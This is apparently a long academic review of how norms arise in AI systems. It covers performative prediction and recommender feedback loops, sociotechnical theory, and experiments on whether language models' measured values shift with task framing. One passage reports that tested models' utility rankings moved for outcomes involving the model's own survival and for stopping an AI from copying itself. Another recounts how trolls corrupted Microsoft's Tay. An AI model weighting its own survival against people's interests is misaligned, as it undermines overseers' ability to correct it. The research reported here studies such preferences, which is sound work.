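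Poechhacker describes three versions of the algorithm, which different groups produced through their own work. For the computer scientists, it was a technique from a handbook, a general solution to a general problem. Within the broadcaster, it was part of the organisation and needed access to databases and usable programme descriptions. To trace those descriptions, Poechhacker went to the video archive to ask how staff produced data, and to the people who used the programme-planning software. The algorithm was also a legal and political problem, because somebody had to turn the duty to present diverse information into something a recommender could calculate.

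That last step involves choices that neither the law nor the handbook settles. For example, a list with a political talk show, a football match and a cookery programme covers varied subjects but may contain only one political opinion, while a list of three talk shows could contain several opinions but little variety of subject. According to Poechhacker, teams work out the values in such a system as they turn a general technique into specific code, and the result depends on whether the technical, organisational and political versions can be reconciled.

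The case is good evidence that a norm can take shape during a project, without any participant having fully formed it at the start. It is weaker evidence for behavioural normativity, since it mostly concerns how a team built the system, not how viewers changed it afterwards. Poechhacker also influenced the process under study by proposing solutions as a member of the team. Somebody who believes in embedded values could accept the whole account, because if the team succeeded, the finished system embodies diversity by van de Poel's definition.

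### Predictions that change their own data

The loop between a system and its users also has a mathematical theory. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and distinguishes it from a model feedback loop, in which earlier predictions affect which data the next model trains on. Recommender systems plausibly involve both loops.

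Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a developer puts that model into use. In ordinary machine learning theory the data distribution is fixed, but here it depends on the model. Repeated retraining means choosing, in each round, the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ ℓ(*Z*; θ) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

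Here ℓ is the error on one example *Z*, and E is the average over examples. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ / β

The number ε measures how strongly people react. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The number γ sets a lower limit on how sharply the error function curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

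Retraining may never settle if the condition fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model is therefore wrong, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

They also use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a film. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of viewers would finish it if the platform predicted 50%, and that each additional point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to that figure, perhaps because the platform displays the film more prominently. A first model predicts 70%, which raises the true figure to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, the true figure rises to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds both settle at 75%. The final prediction is right, but five of those points exist only because the platform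 made the prediction. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that viewers would have behaved that way anyway, which makes Grosman and Reigeluth's question about false recommendations precise.

A loop can also have more than one resting point. The next example is again an illustration and not data. Suppose a platform carries two genres and shows each in proportion to its share of last month's viewing. Suppose also that people prefer what is familiar, so the chance that they accept a suggestion rises in proportion to the same share. If one genre's share is *s*, next month it will be

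*s*² / ( *s*² + (1 − *s*)² )

A genre that starts at 55% grows to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four months, while one that starts at 45% falls to 40%, 31%, 17% and 4%. An exactly even split would last, but a small accident would end it, because near the middle any gap roughly doubles every month. The platform therefore has multiple equilibria, like the villages with their different crop shares, and the quality of the genres does not affect which one it reaches.

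The outcome depends heavily on how much of the viewing goes through the loop. If only 40% follows this rule and the rest always splits evenly, the genre with 55% drifts back towards half. If 80% follows the rule, that genre climbs to about 89% and stays there. The tipping point is where 50% of the viewing follows the rule. Below that, gaps shrink from month to month, as they do under Perdomo and colleagues' condition.

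Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated a more realistic loop using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user took a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender was periodically retrained on the results. At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates could appear to have more varied consumption. But when the researchers held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, individual variety fell under every recommender they tried.

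That looks like an effect of the loop, but the adoption rate mainly affected the level of variety, not its long-term direction. When simulated users chose independently, 80% of their options were already popular or ones they had chosen before. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the habits the researchers gave these users. Barlacchi and colleagues note that some experiments with real users found that recommendations broaden what individuals consume, while others found that they narrow it.

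### Is there something underneath the loop?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason to doubt that the search for true norms should be put off for ever. Suppose that the average outcome for a video has one part that depends on its quality *q*, whatever the model does, and another that depends on the current prediction *f*ₜ. Retraining with squared error then makes the next prediction

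*f*ₜ₊₁ = *a* · *q* + *b* · *f*ₜ

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the platform's own ranking counts nine times as much as quality, but the predictions still end up equal to *q*, wherever they start. The gap between the predictions and *q* shrinks by a tenth in each round, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If *b* is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't settle, but Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions after each round still leads to the right ranking, though not the right absolute numbers.

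This seriously challenges the view that a strong feedback loop must hide what people wanted beforehand. But the ranking reliably reflects those preferences only if the platform influences every item about equally. Hardt's formulas also cover uneven influence, where each item's prediction settles at its independent part divided by (1 − *b*). For example, if two songs have independent parts of 0.2 and 0.1, and *b* is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, their predictions settle at 0.4 and 0.5, so the song with less appeal of its own ranks higher.

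The result also assumes that an independent part exists. This is plausible for the sound quality of a recording but false for a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Many social norms probably lie between the two, so someone who holds the situated view can reply that Hardt has assumed what is in dispute. The reply is fair, but it replaces a general claim about "true norms" with a question to ask of each norm separately.

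The same question arises for language models trained on text from earlier models. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, reports that retraining converges if the share of generated text is small enough. In Hardt's idealised version, any constant share of fresh human text is enough for convergence. If 90% of the text comes from the previous model, the gap between the model and human writing still shrinks by a tenth each round. But if people have begun to write like the models, their fresh text is no longer a fixed target.

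Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, dropped the limit on how strongly people may react. Without that limit, sometimes no single stable model exists, and even when one does, finding it may be computationally intractable. These problems can arise wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, some schools offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

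Their solution is to choose at random among the models from successive rounds. They proved that this mixture is stable, however people respond, as long as no single fixed model would have done much better on the data from those rounds. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a mixture of predictions just above and just below a half would work. Stability is then a property of the set of models together with people's responses, and no single model has it. That fits the situated view well, although stability only means that no other model would fit the resulting data better, and the people involved may still dislike the result.

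### Whether the view explains or only redescribes

Critics can object that "instituting norms" is just a grand name for influencing behaviour. By Westra and colleagues' test, a genre with 96% of the viewing is so far only a regularity, like the animals at their water source. Grosman and Reigeluth use "norm" more broadly, for something that can describe ways of behaving as well as prescribe them, and they hold that these two meanings usually can't be separated. However, if any shift in behaviour counts as instituting a norm, then building a new road institutes norms too.

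A better reply is to look for sanctions inside the loop. A film-maker whose work doesn't resemble what the system already promotes may get fewer viewers, and so has a reason to conform. If film-makers come to treat low visibility as a judgement on their work, and advise newcomers accordingly, the loop has produced something much closer to a norm. Researchers could find out whether this happens by talking to film-makers, but not from the viewing figures.

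Lee and Björklund Larsen (2019), in *How should we theorize algorithms?*, raise a different worry, that researchers who concentrate on practice may overlook what engineers built an algorithm to do. Studies of practice can still reveal a good deal. For example, the sociologist Malte Ziewitz and a friend drew up strict rules for turning at junctions, tried to follow them through Oxford, and were soon debating what the rules required. Lee and Björklund Larsen also mention critics who say that accounts based on relations between people and machines are apolitical and ignore the struggles of weaker parties. The first criticism applies only partly to Grosman and Reigeluth, because they consider the engineers' metrics and data as well as the activity.

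Putting off the search for true norms is a choice about what to study, so no finding could refute it, but findings could refute claims about particular loops. To test such a claim, a platform could divide similar users into two groups and give each a recommender with the same objective but a different starting point, retrained only on that group's data. If both groups ended up with the same habits, something independent of the loop's history would probably explain them, such as shared tastes or the common objective. If their habits ended up far apart, the loop's history would explain the difference.

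Records of retraining could also show how strong the influence is. In the film example, the predictions went from 70% to 74% to 74.8%, rising by 4 points and then by 0.8. The second rise divided by the first is 0.2, which equals the strength of the platform's influence. Hardt proves a general version of this calculation. It needs only three successive models, but it fails if tastes or people's reactions change for other reasons in the meantime.

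A platform may also be limited in what it can learn about people while it is changing them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) found a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an app's existing users might take up whatever it recommends while potential users stay away for that reason, and the developer's data would show only the success.

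Grosman and Reigeluth's argument about recommenders relies on periodic retraining, so it is harder to apply to a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Reigeluth suggests that prompts give ChatGPT new occasions to enrich its model of language. But an ordinary prompt doesn't change the weights, and it affects a later version only if the developer trains on it.

People can still react to a frozen model. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the model's parameters θ stay the same, but the data distribution *D*(θ) still differs from what it would have been without the model. Suppose many applicants use one chatbot to write their covering letters, and employers come to expect its tidy paragraphs and reject letters without them. That would be a new norm, enforced by rejection, and the chatbot would have contributed to it without learning anything.

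Grosman and Reigeluth could welcome this example, because they hold that norms are set in the activity and not in the machine. But a printed guide to letter-writing can help set norms in the same way. With retraining, people's reactions to earlier output change later output, whereas the guide stays the same until its next edition. Between releases, a chatbot with fixed weights is much like the guide in this respect, except that it can respond to what each applicant types.

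## The view that technical and social causes cannot be separated

A third group of researchers doubts that anyone can draw a line between the software and the people when explaining where norms come from. A chatbot, for example, can change what employers expect of a covering letter only together with the applicants and the employers themselves. Those who think norms are in the model and those who think they arise in the activity could both draw such a line, and disagree only about how much lies on each side.

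The case for this view combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first, about what exists, is that nothing is purely technical or purely social. The second, about history, is that values and technologies shape each other over time, so it is a mistake to speak of putting a value into a machine. The third, about causes, is that when people and machines produce a result together, nobody can say how much of it is due to each. Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

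### Parts that are both social and technical

Hotels want guests to hand in their room keys when they go out, but a polite notice often isn't enough. The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1991), in *Technology is Society Made Durable*, describes managers who attached a heavy weight to each key, so that guests were glad to leave it at the desk. Latour argues that objects make social arrangements last, and that social theory had trouble explaining order and power because it left objects out.

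This view is central to actor-network theory, in which the ability to act comes from connections between people and things. When a hotel manager attaches a weight to room keys so that guests will return them, neither the manager nor the weight gets the keys back alone, though the two are not alike. Francis Lee explains in *Reassembling Agency* (2025) that researchers who use the theory do describe differences between kinds of actor, but they try to observe which ones shape the outcome instead of deciding beforehand. For example, a laboratory that imports an algorithm also imports choices that people made elsewhere, and these limit what its own staff can choose.

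Orlikowski (2007), in *Sociomaterial Practices*, proposes that people and devices have no fixed characteristics of their own before they enter into relations with each other, which she calls "constitutive entanglement". Many theories make the weaker claim that people and technology influence each other, which assumes two separate things that then interact.

In Orlikowski's example, a small private equity firm gave 27 of its staff BlackBerrys in 2000 to help them manage their busy work and family lives. These early handheld devices received email at any hour. Four years later, a senior associate said that most colleagues checked theirs at least every seven or eight minutes. Staff felt obliged to look, assumed that everyone else was looking, and strengthened the expectation each time they answered. This is close to a social norm, and it is hard to classify its cause as either technical or social.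 The device forced nobody to reply, but staff could hardly have expected replies within minutes if messages had come by post.

Language models also make the claim about existence plausible. A model's weights are numbers in a computer, but their values depend on what people wrote and which answers raters preferred. A purely technical part of a chatbot would have to be something like its electricity supply.

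However, the effects of different parts may still be separable. The firm could have set the devices to deliver email once an hour to see whether the habit faded. Orlikowski's other main example relies on a similar comparison. Google's search engine ranks a page partly by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are, so its results depend on both engineers' code and the choices of millions of people who make web pages. In 2006 Google launched a censored version for China, in which a search for the banned Falun Gong movement returned only articles denouncing it. Readers can see what the censorship did by comparing those results with uncensored ones.

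### Values and technologies that change each other

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* that it is wrong to describe values as "embedded" in AI, in either of the two senses people give to "AI". If AI means programs, computers and robots, values can't be in it, because a value is something people regard as important and code is a different kind of thing. If AI means a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who design, supply and use the programs, values are involved, but the people hold them.

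Values also change, which makes them awkward to insert into a system. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before using them in experiments. A designer who had built "respect for persons" into a hospital system in 1960 would have given it a different meaning.

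Their main example is an experiment in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for science and technology jobs on a social network. They designed the advertisement to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each slot based on advertisers' bids and the predicted chance of a click. Companies selling products bid heavily to reach young women, so women cost more to reach. An engineer who searched the code for a preference for men might well have found none. The outcome came from the auction rule combined with advertisers' budgets, which reflected stereotypes about shopping.

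Johnson and Verdicchio call the relationship co-production, meaning that technology and society make each other. They use the example of Microsoft's Tay, a program that posted on Twitter and learned from other users' posts. Trolls taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Racism in society shaped Tay, and Tay in turn led people to apply the word "racism" to a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that programmers could have prevented this by changing code alone, because they would have needed up-to-date knowledge of a society's attitudes and control over who talked to the program. Developers have since made chatbots much harder to corrupt by training them on example answers and ratings. This partly supports their argument, because the training changes the model's weights but relies on people for knowledge of social attitudes.

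The argument is less convincing against van de Poel's account of embodied values. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that Hamas finds a tactic for getting missiles past Iron Dome, the Israeli anti-missile system that its designers meant to protect Israeli lives. The code has not changed, so they ask whether somebody has "disembedded" the value, and conclude that it was never in the code. They add that other groups associate the same system with different values, such as hegemony.

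A lock's security depends on the tools thieves have as well as on the lock, so a new lockpick can make it insecure. But a locksmith can still examine the lock to find out which tools will open it. Van de Poel also counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system, so the two accounts differ less than the dispute over "embedding" suggests. People must interpret a result before anyone can call it biased, but fewer women saw the job advertisement whether or not anyone called the result biased.

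Researchers can see values and technology shape each other by watching engineers at work. Lee's field guide to this, *The practices and politics of machine learning* (2025), identifies four moments when technical work becomes political choice: feature extraction, vectorisation, clustering and data drift. An invented version of the surveillance system at the Swedish nuclear sites can illustrate them.

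In feature extraction, engineers choose which aspects of the world the system will use. If they include a person's speed and path but leave out the time of day, the system can't learn to treat a runner at noon differently from a runner at three in the morning.

Vectorisation turns each case into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that a computer can calculate how alike two cases are. Suppose the engineers describe people by speed in metres per second and distance from the fence in metres. A stranger is at (3, 20), a known jogger was at (3, 30), and an actor playing an intruder was at (6, 20). The stranger is 10 units from the jogger and 3 from the intruder, so a system that copies the label of the nearest case raises the alarm. If the engineers measure distance in kilometres instead, the stranger is 0.01 units from the jogger and still 3 from the intruder, so the system stays silent.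 Engineers usually rescale the numbers to avoid this, but they must then choose how much a difference in speed should count against a difference in position. The categories behind the numbers also have a history. *Visions of vectors* (2024) followed people learning machine learning in Chicago, and argues that the vectors they worked with relate data over a persistent colonial image of race.

Bechmann and Bowker argue in *Unsupervised by any other name* that people produce knowledge at several points in clustering, even though it groups similar cases without labels and can seem autonomous. If a system clustered people walking past a fence, for example, somebody would have to decide whether to sort them into three groups or thirty, and whether to call one group "loiterers" or "birdwatchers".

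Data drift occurs when the world comes to differ from the data a system was trained on. If the council opens a cycle path beside the plant, the system may start raising alarms about cyclists. The engineers can retrain it to treat cycling past the fence as normal, or let it continue to treat cycling as suspicious.

Lee's approach suits choices like these, which engineers may consider routine and never write down. But observation alone can't show how much a choice mattered. That requires changing only the unit of distance and counting the alarms.

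### Sorting by what a thing does

Grosman and Reigeluth raise a different objection to studies of how social standards get into technical systems. Such studies require researchers to first separate the social parts from the technical ones, they argue, and many components are hard to classify as either. They still consider these studies a necessary starting point, and their own account of the surveillance project is one.

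Graphics processors are a good example from the history of neural networks. In the late 1990s Nvidia equipped its graphics cards with specialised processors for video games, which have to recalculate millions of pixels at once. About ten years later, researchers noticed that training a neural network involves the same kind of calculation, many matrix operations that can run in parallel. Training that had taken weeks became much faster, and neural networks spread. The processors are technical devices, but they exist because people wanted more realistic games, so there is a case for calling them either a technical or a social cause.

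Grosman and Reigeluth's remedy is to classify things by the operations they perform rather than by their properties. They discuss the processor under technical normativity, the way techniques constrain engineering, because it widened the range of problems that engineers could solve. A labelled dataset consists of computer files, but it belongs under socio-technical normativity because it sets the standard for what counts as an error. The same thing can also perform more than one operation, as when a recommender both follows norms and helps to institute them.

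Critics could point out that applying the labels "technical" and "socio-technical" to operations instead of parts still leaves the problem of separating the two, but operations are easier to investigate. Researchers can find out what a graphics processor does by trying to train the same network without it, while no experiment can settle whether the processor is social.

### Bricks, mortar and percentages

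The claim about causes is the easiest of the three to make exact, because geneticists had the same argument about nature and nurture. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Similarly, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

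A hypothetical example shows why technical and social causes are hard to separate. A developer wants a chatbot to respect a community's customs and scores it by the proportion of test scenes in which its answer fits the custom. The developer can train on new data, use a new training method, or do both.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| New data | 0.60 | 0.95 |

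The two changes together raise the score by 0.45. If the developer counts the data first, the data account for the rise from 0.50 to 0.60, which is 22% of the total gain, and the method accounts for the other 78%. If the developer counts the method first, it adds only 0.05, and the data account for the rise from 0.55 to 0.95, which is 89% of the total. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about the chatbot makes either order the right one.

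The trouble comes from the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present:

0.95 − 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.30

Two thirds of the improvement is of this kind and, like the wall, needs both contributions. If the score with both changes had been 0.65, there would have been no interaction, and the data would have added 0.10 and the method 0.05 in either order. Lewontin accepts that causes have definite shares in this additive case, but warns against assuming that causes are additive. An interaction that is small within a narrow range of conditions may be large outside it. In data on fruit fly larvae that Lewontin reproduces, most genetic types reacted differently to temperature, and a type that survived better than another at one temperature often did worse at a different one.

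A common way around this problem is to average over the possible orders, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. The data add 0.10 when they come first and 0.40 when they come second, an average of 0.25, or 56% of the gain. The method adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, an average of 0.20, or 44%. These shares add up to the whole gain and don't depend on an arbitrary order, so they are a reasonable way to divide a bonus between the data team and the training team.

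But they don't describe what either change does. Adding the new data to the original chatbot raises its score by 0.10, and removing that data from the finished chatbot lowers its score by 0.40. No single change in the table raises or lowers the score by 0.25.

The shares also depend on how the developer lists the causes. Suppose the new method consists of new guidelines for raters and a new reward formula, and neither has any effect without the other. The four scores in the table stay the same, but if the developer treats the guidelines and the formula as separate causes and averages over all six orders, the data's share drops from 56% to 44%.

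Statisticians often ask instead how much of the variation among many cases goes with each factor. Lewontin mainly argues against the belief that the answer reveals causes. A trait can be fully heritable in a population, meaning that all the variation in it goes with genetic differences, yet a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely. Otherwise, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable. By the same reasoning, even if 80% of the variation in chatbots' scores went with their pretraining data, post-training might still change those scores a great deal.

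The answer also depends on which cases are in the sample. In the invented example, switching method changes the score by 0.05 among chatbots with the old data and by 0.35 among those with the new. Variance is calculated from squared differences, so if half of each group uses each method, the method accounts for 49 times as much variance in the second group. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If equal numbers of chatbots have each of the four combinations of data and method, the variance of their scores is about 0.031. If every developer then adopts the new method, the chatbots differ only in their data, but the variance rises to 0.040.

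Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for not clearly separating observed effects from the measurable factors behind them. The table of scores has the same limitation. It shows that something in the new data matters, but not whether it is the etiquette guides, the forum arguments or the greater share of text from the community.

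### What remains of the distinction

Lewontin advises studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction (unrelated to social norms), a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of chatbot scores is a small example. It shows that changing only the data raises the score by 0.10 with the old method and by 0.40 with the new one, though it doesn't assign each cause a share of the improvement. Each effect is definite once the developer specifies what stays fixed. A developer who can afford only one change should buy the data, and one who can afford both should make both. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance, but argues that a better measure of causal strength exists.

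The view is correct that an outcome can't be divided into technical and social shares, but it is wrong if it means that researchers can't separate the effects of these causes. They can do so for real models, for instance by combining different mixtures of opinion with different training methods and comparing the results.

The best-known defence of the distinction between technical and social causes in computer systems is *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. They call a system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly, and they sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that predate the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design decisions. In one of their examples, a program that matches organ donors with patients lists the candidates over several screens,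 and those on the first screen have a better chance of being chosen. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers expected.

The job advertisement shows both the value and the limits of this scheme. A recruiter who asked the network to avoid women would have introduced a preexisting bias, and the network could have refused the order. The unfair result that Lambrecht and Tucker found was partly technical, because the auction favoured viewers who were cheaper to reach. It was arguably also partly emergent, if the network had designed the auction for shops and recruiters later began to use it. One unfair result can therefore have several origins, but each suggests a different remedy, such as a rule for advertisers, a change to the auction or a check on what happens after new kinds of customer arrive.

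Grosman and Reigeluth's objection also largely doesn't apply to Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme, even though the scheme uses the word "technical". The scheme mostly classifies a bias by whether it arose before the system existed, during its design or once people were using it. We can tell that the donor list's problem entered with the design of its screens without deciding whether the list is essentially social. Some people want to distinguish the periods before and after deployment for policy reasons, and that distinction also relies on time.

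Some sociologists and organisation researchers defend separation on similar grounds. The sociologist Margaret Archer used the term "analytic dualism" for studying social structures and people's actions as distinct things, even though they never occur apart. Structures exist before the people who act within them, and those actions then preserve or change the structures for whoever comes next. This can be applied to the private equity firm, which issued the BlackBerrys in 2000. The habit of constant checking developed afterwards and became part of the conditions for anyone who joined later.

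Researchers who study technology in organisations still disagree about whether the social and the technical can be separated. *Past and Recent Conceptualisations of Sociomateriality* (Bavdaz, 2018) contrasts Orlikowski's "constitutive entanglement" with Paul Leonardi's "imbrication", a word for the overlapping of roof tiles. The tiles keep out rain only together, but a roofer can still replace a single cracked one. In practice the two positions may differ little, because Orlikowski also allows a distinction between people and artefacts as long as it is "analytical only".

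Feedback loops make effects harder to separate, because a platform that replaces its recommender soon has different data as well. An engineer could still test what the new recommender would have done with the old data by running it on stored records, but the results might not be very informative about the live platform, where the old data no longer appear. It is more useful to ask what happens if the platform changes the recommender on a certain day and lets events take their course. That question also has a definite answer, but the answer includes the viewers' reactions, so the outcome can't be attributed to the software alone.

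## Whether a measured norm belongs to the model or to the setting of the test

Unlike a live platform, a language model with fixed weights doesn't change while researchers are measuring it, so they can give the same model several tasks and see whether its apparent values change. If training embeds norms in the model, a preference that appears in a questionnaire should reappear when the model drafts a news article or advises a parent. If norms arise in the activity, the answers should change with the task. Those who think technical and social causes are inseparable might expect each task to affect different models differently, so that nobody could predict an answer from the model or the task alone.

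If a model's answer changes from one task to another, that alone is weak evidence that the task caused the change, because models also change their answers for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options. Researchers need to know how much answers vary for such reasons before they can draw conclusions about tasks.

### How the instruments fail

Researchers can score a model's answer to a questionnaire in several ways. They can look up the probability that the model gives to each option's letter as its next token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. They can calculate how probable the model finds the whole answer, such as "A. Very important". Or they can let the model write its answer several times and count the results. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 206 questions from the World Values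 Survey.

Reading a model's answer probabilities and sampling its written answers can give different results for the same model. If a model gives an option a probability of 10%, the first method records this, but a researcher who samples five written answers at a common sampling setting has an 81% chance of never seeing that option. Many models also treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and reading the wrong token could change more than half of a model's final answers.

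Shen and colleagues also varied the questions without changing their meaning. They began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", added a sample question about which animal lives in water, reversed the order of the labels, and replaced letters with digits. All three scoring methods gave noticeably different results after these changes. Scoring the whole answer was generally the most consistent method, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B generation, so current ones may be more consistent.

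A method can give steady results and still be useless, as it would be if it gave every option the same probability whatever the question. Shen and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's measured values matched its ratings of actions. In one scene, somebody's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or looks for a nearby care home. A model whose measured values gave family high importance should prefer preparing the room. The correlations between measured values and action ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

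Forced choices between two options avoid some of these problems but are sensitive to the order of the options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 combinations of model, prompt format and settings. Order affected the choices in all 18 that had enough usable data, with ten leaning towards the option labelled A and eight towards B. The typical lean was about two percentage points, but the largest raised A's share to 66%. Asking in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, shows which choices flip, but discarding those choices loses data.

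A scene that calls for a free answer has no options to reorder, but a person or a program must decide which values the answer expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scoring methods on the same answers. One found no value in 47% of them, while the other four found at least one in nearly all. That method and one of the others agreed on an answer's leading value only 31% of the time. Three human annotators reached only moderate agreement on a sample of 200 answers.

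### The same choices in five settings

Trhlik and colleagues set out to distinguish the effects of a change of task from trivial effects. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results may not carry over to newer and more capable models.

Each model faced the same choices in five settings. In the neutral setting, it saw only the question. In the other four, the prompt began with a statement that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary), and the options were followed by an instruction to write the piece and state its choice. The model could reason for a few hundred words first. It had no instruction to play a character, although a vlog script requires it to speak in the first person on the user's behalf.

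An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had found a consistent preference for the Global North and treated it as a built-in feature of such systems. To test whether such preferences persist when the task changes, Trhlik and colleagues paired 15 countries in every combination and asked which country had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy. They repeated each comparison 20 times with the countries in each order, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model. A second experiment, on utilities, brought the total to more than 1.2 million choices.

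The researchers compared every pair of settings for every model and question, making 300 comparisons. The model's choices differed significantly between the two settings in 37% of them, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15. Choices shifted more often on questions of taste (40%) than on the questions about democracy and life expectancy (31%).

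For comparison, the researchers tested minor changes on Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording the instructions significantly changed the model's choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, did so in 8 of 150 (5%). Changing the setting did so in 22 of 60 (37%). This is good evidence that the setting matters more than the wording, though only for one model's views on countries.

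The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including receiving $10,000, saving 100 bees and averting one death in South Asia. Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstonian utilities in each setting, as Mazeika and colleagues had done in their work. The broad order of the outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. For example, nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every setting.

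The detailed ranking was less stable. About 61% of outcomes, most often those involving animals, human lives or the model's own survival, changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three settings.

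The exchange rates between outcomes changed even more. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero. Suppose that in a news article, averting a death has a utility of 6 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2. Averting the death then counts for three times as much as the money. If the utilities in a vlog script were 6 and 4, it would count for only one and a half times as much. The model would prefer averting the death in both settings, but the exchange rate would be half as large in the vlog script.

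For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate across the five settings by the lowest. The median result was 2.47 when averaged over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For human life against money, the result was 1.89, which means the ratio of their utilities nearly doubled. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but the sum of money could change by more or less than that, because twice the money rarely has twice the utility.

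The figure of 2.47 compares only the two most extreme of five settings. Between two typical settings, the exchange rate changed by a factor of 1.55. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, as models did in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, its figure fell from 2.33 to 1.36, so much of the change seems to arise while a model reasons about the piece it is writing. The checks on wording and temperature didn't cover exchange rates, so it is unclear how much of the remaining change is noise. The country results don't depend on reasoning in this way. Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning and in 22 with it.

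The neutral setting was also a poor baseline. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit setting differed more from the rest. In the country experiment, models reasoned formally in the neutral setting and hedged more than in any other, and all five favoured the Global North more than they did on average. A questionnaire with no stated task therefore measures behaviour in one particular setting rather than how a model behaves independently of setting.

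These results don't show that a model's own preferences changed. A speechwriter who works for both a trade union and an employers' federation will write different things about strikes for each without changing her mind. Similarly, a model that drafts a Reddit post may be estimating what its user or a typical Reddit member would want to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these explanations, but point out that the measurements depend on context either way.

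### Declared values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on the values they declare by comparing their answers to a questionnaire with their choices in realistic scenes. The questionnaire contains 40 short portraits based on Schwartz's ten basic values, and respondents rate how closely each portrait resembles them.

For the scenes, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics from Reddit. Two language models wrote actions to match the ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one question, a parent learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner at a bouncy castle party. Her options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the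 parents had agreed.

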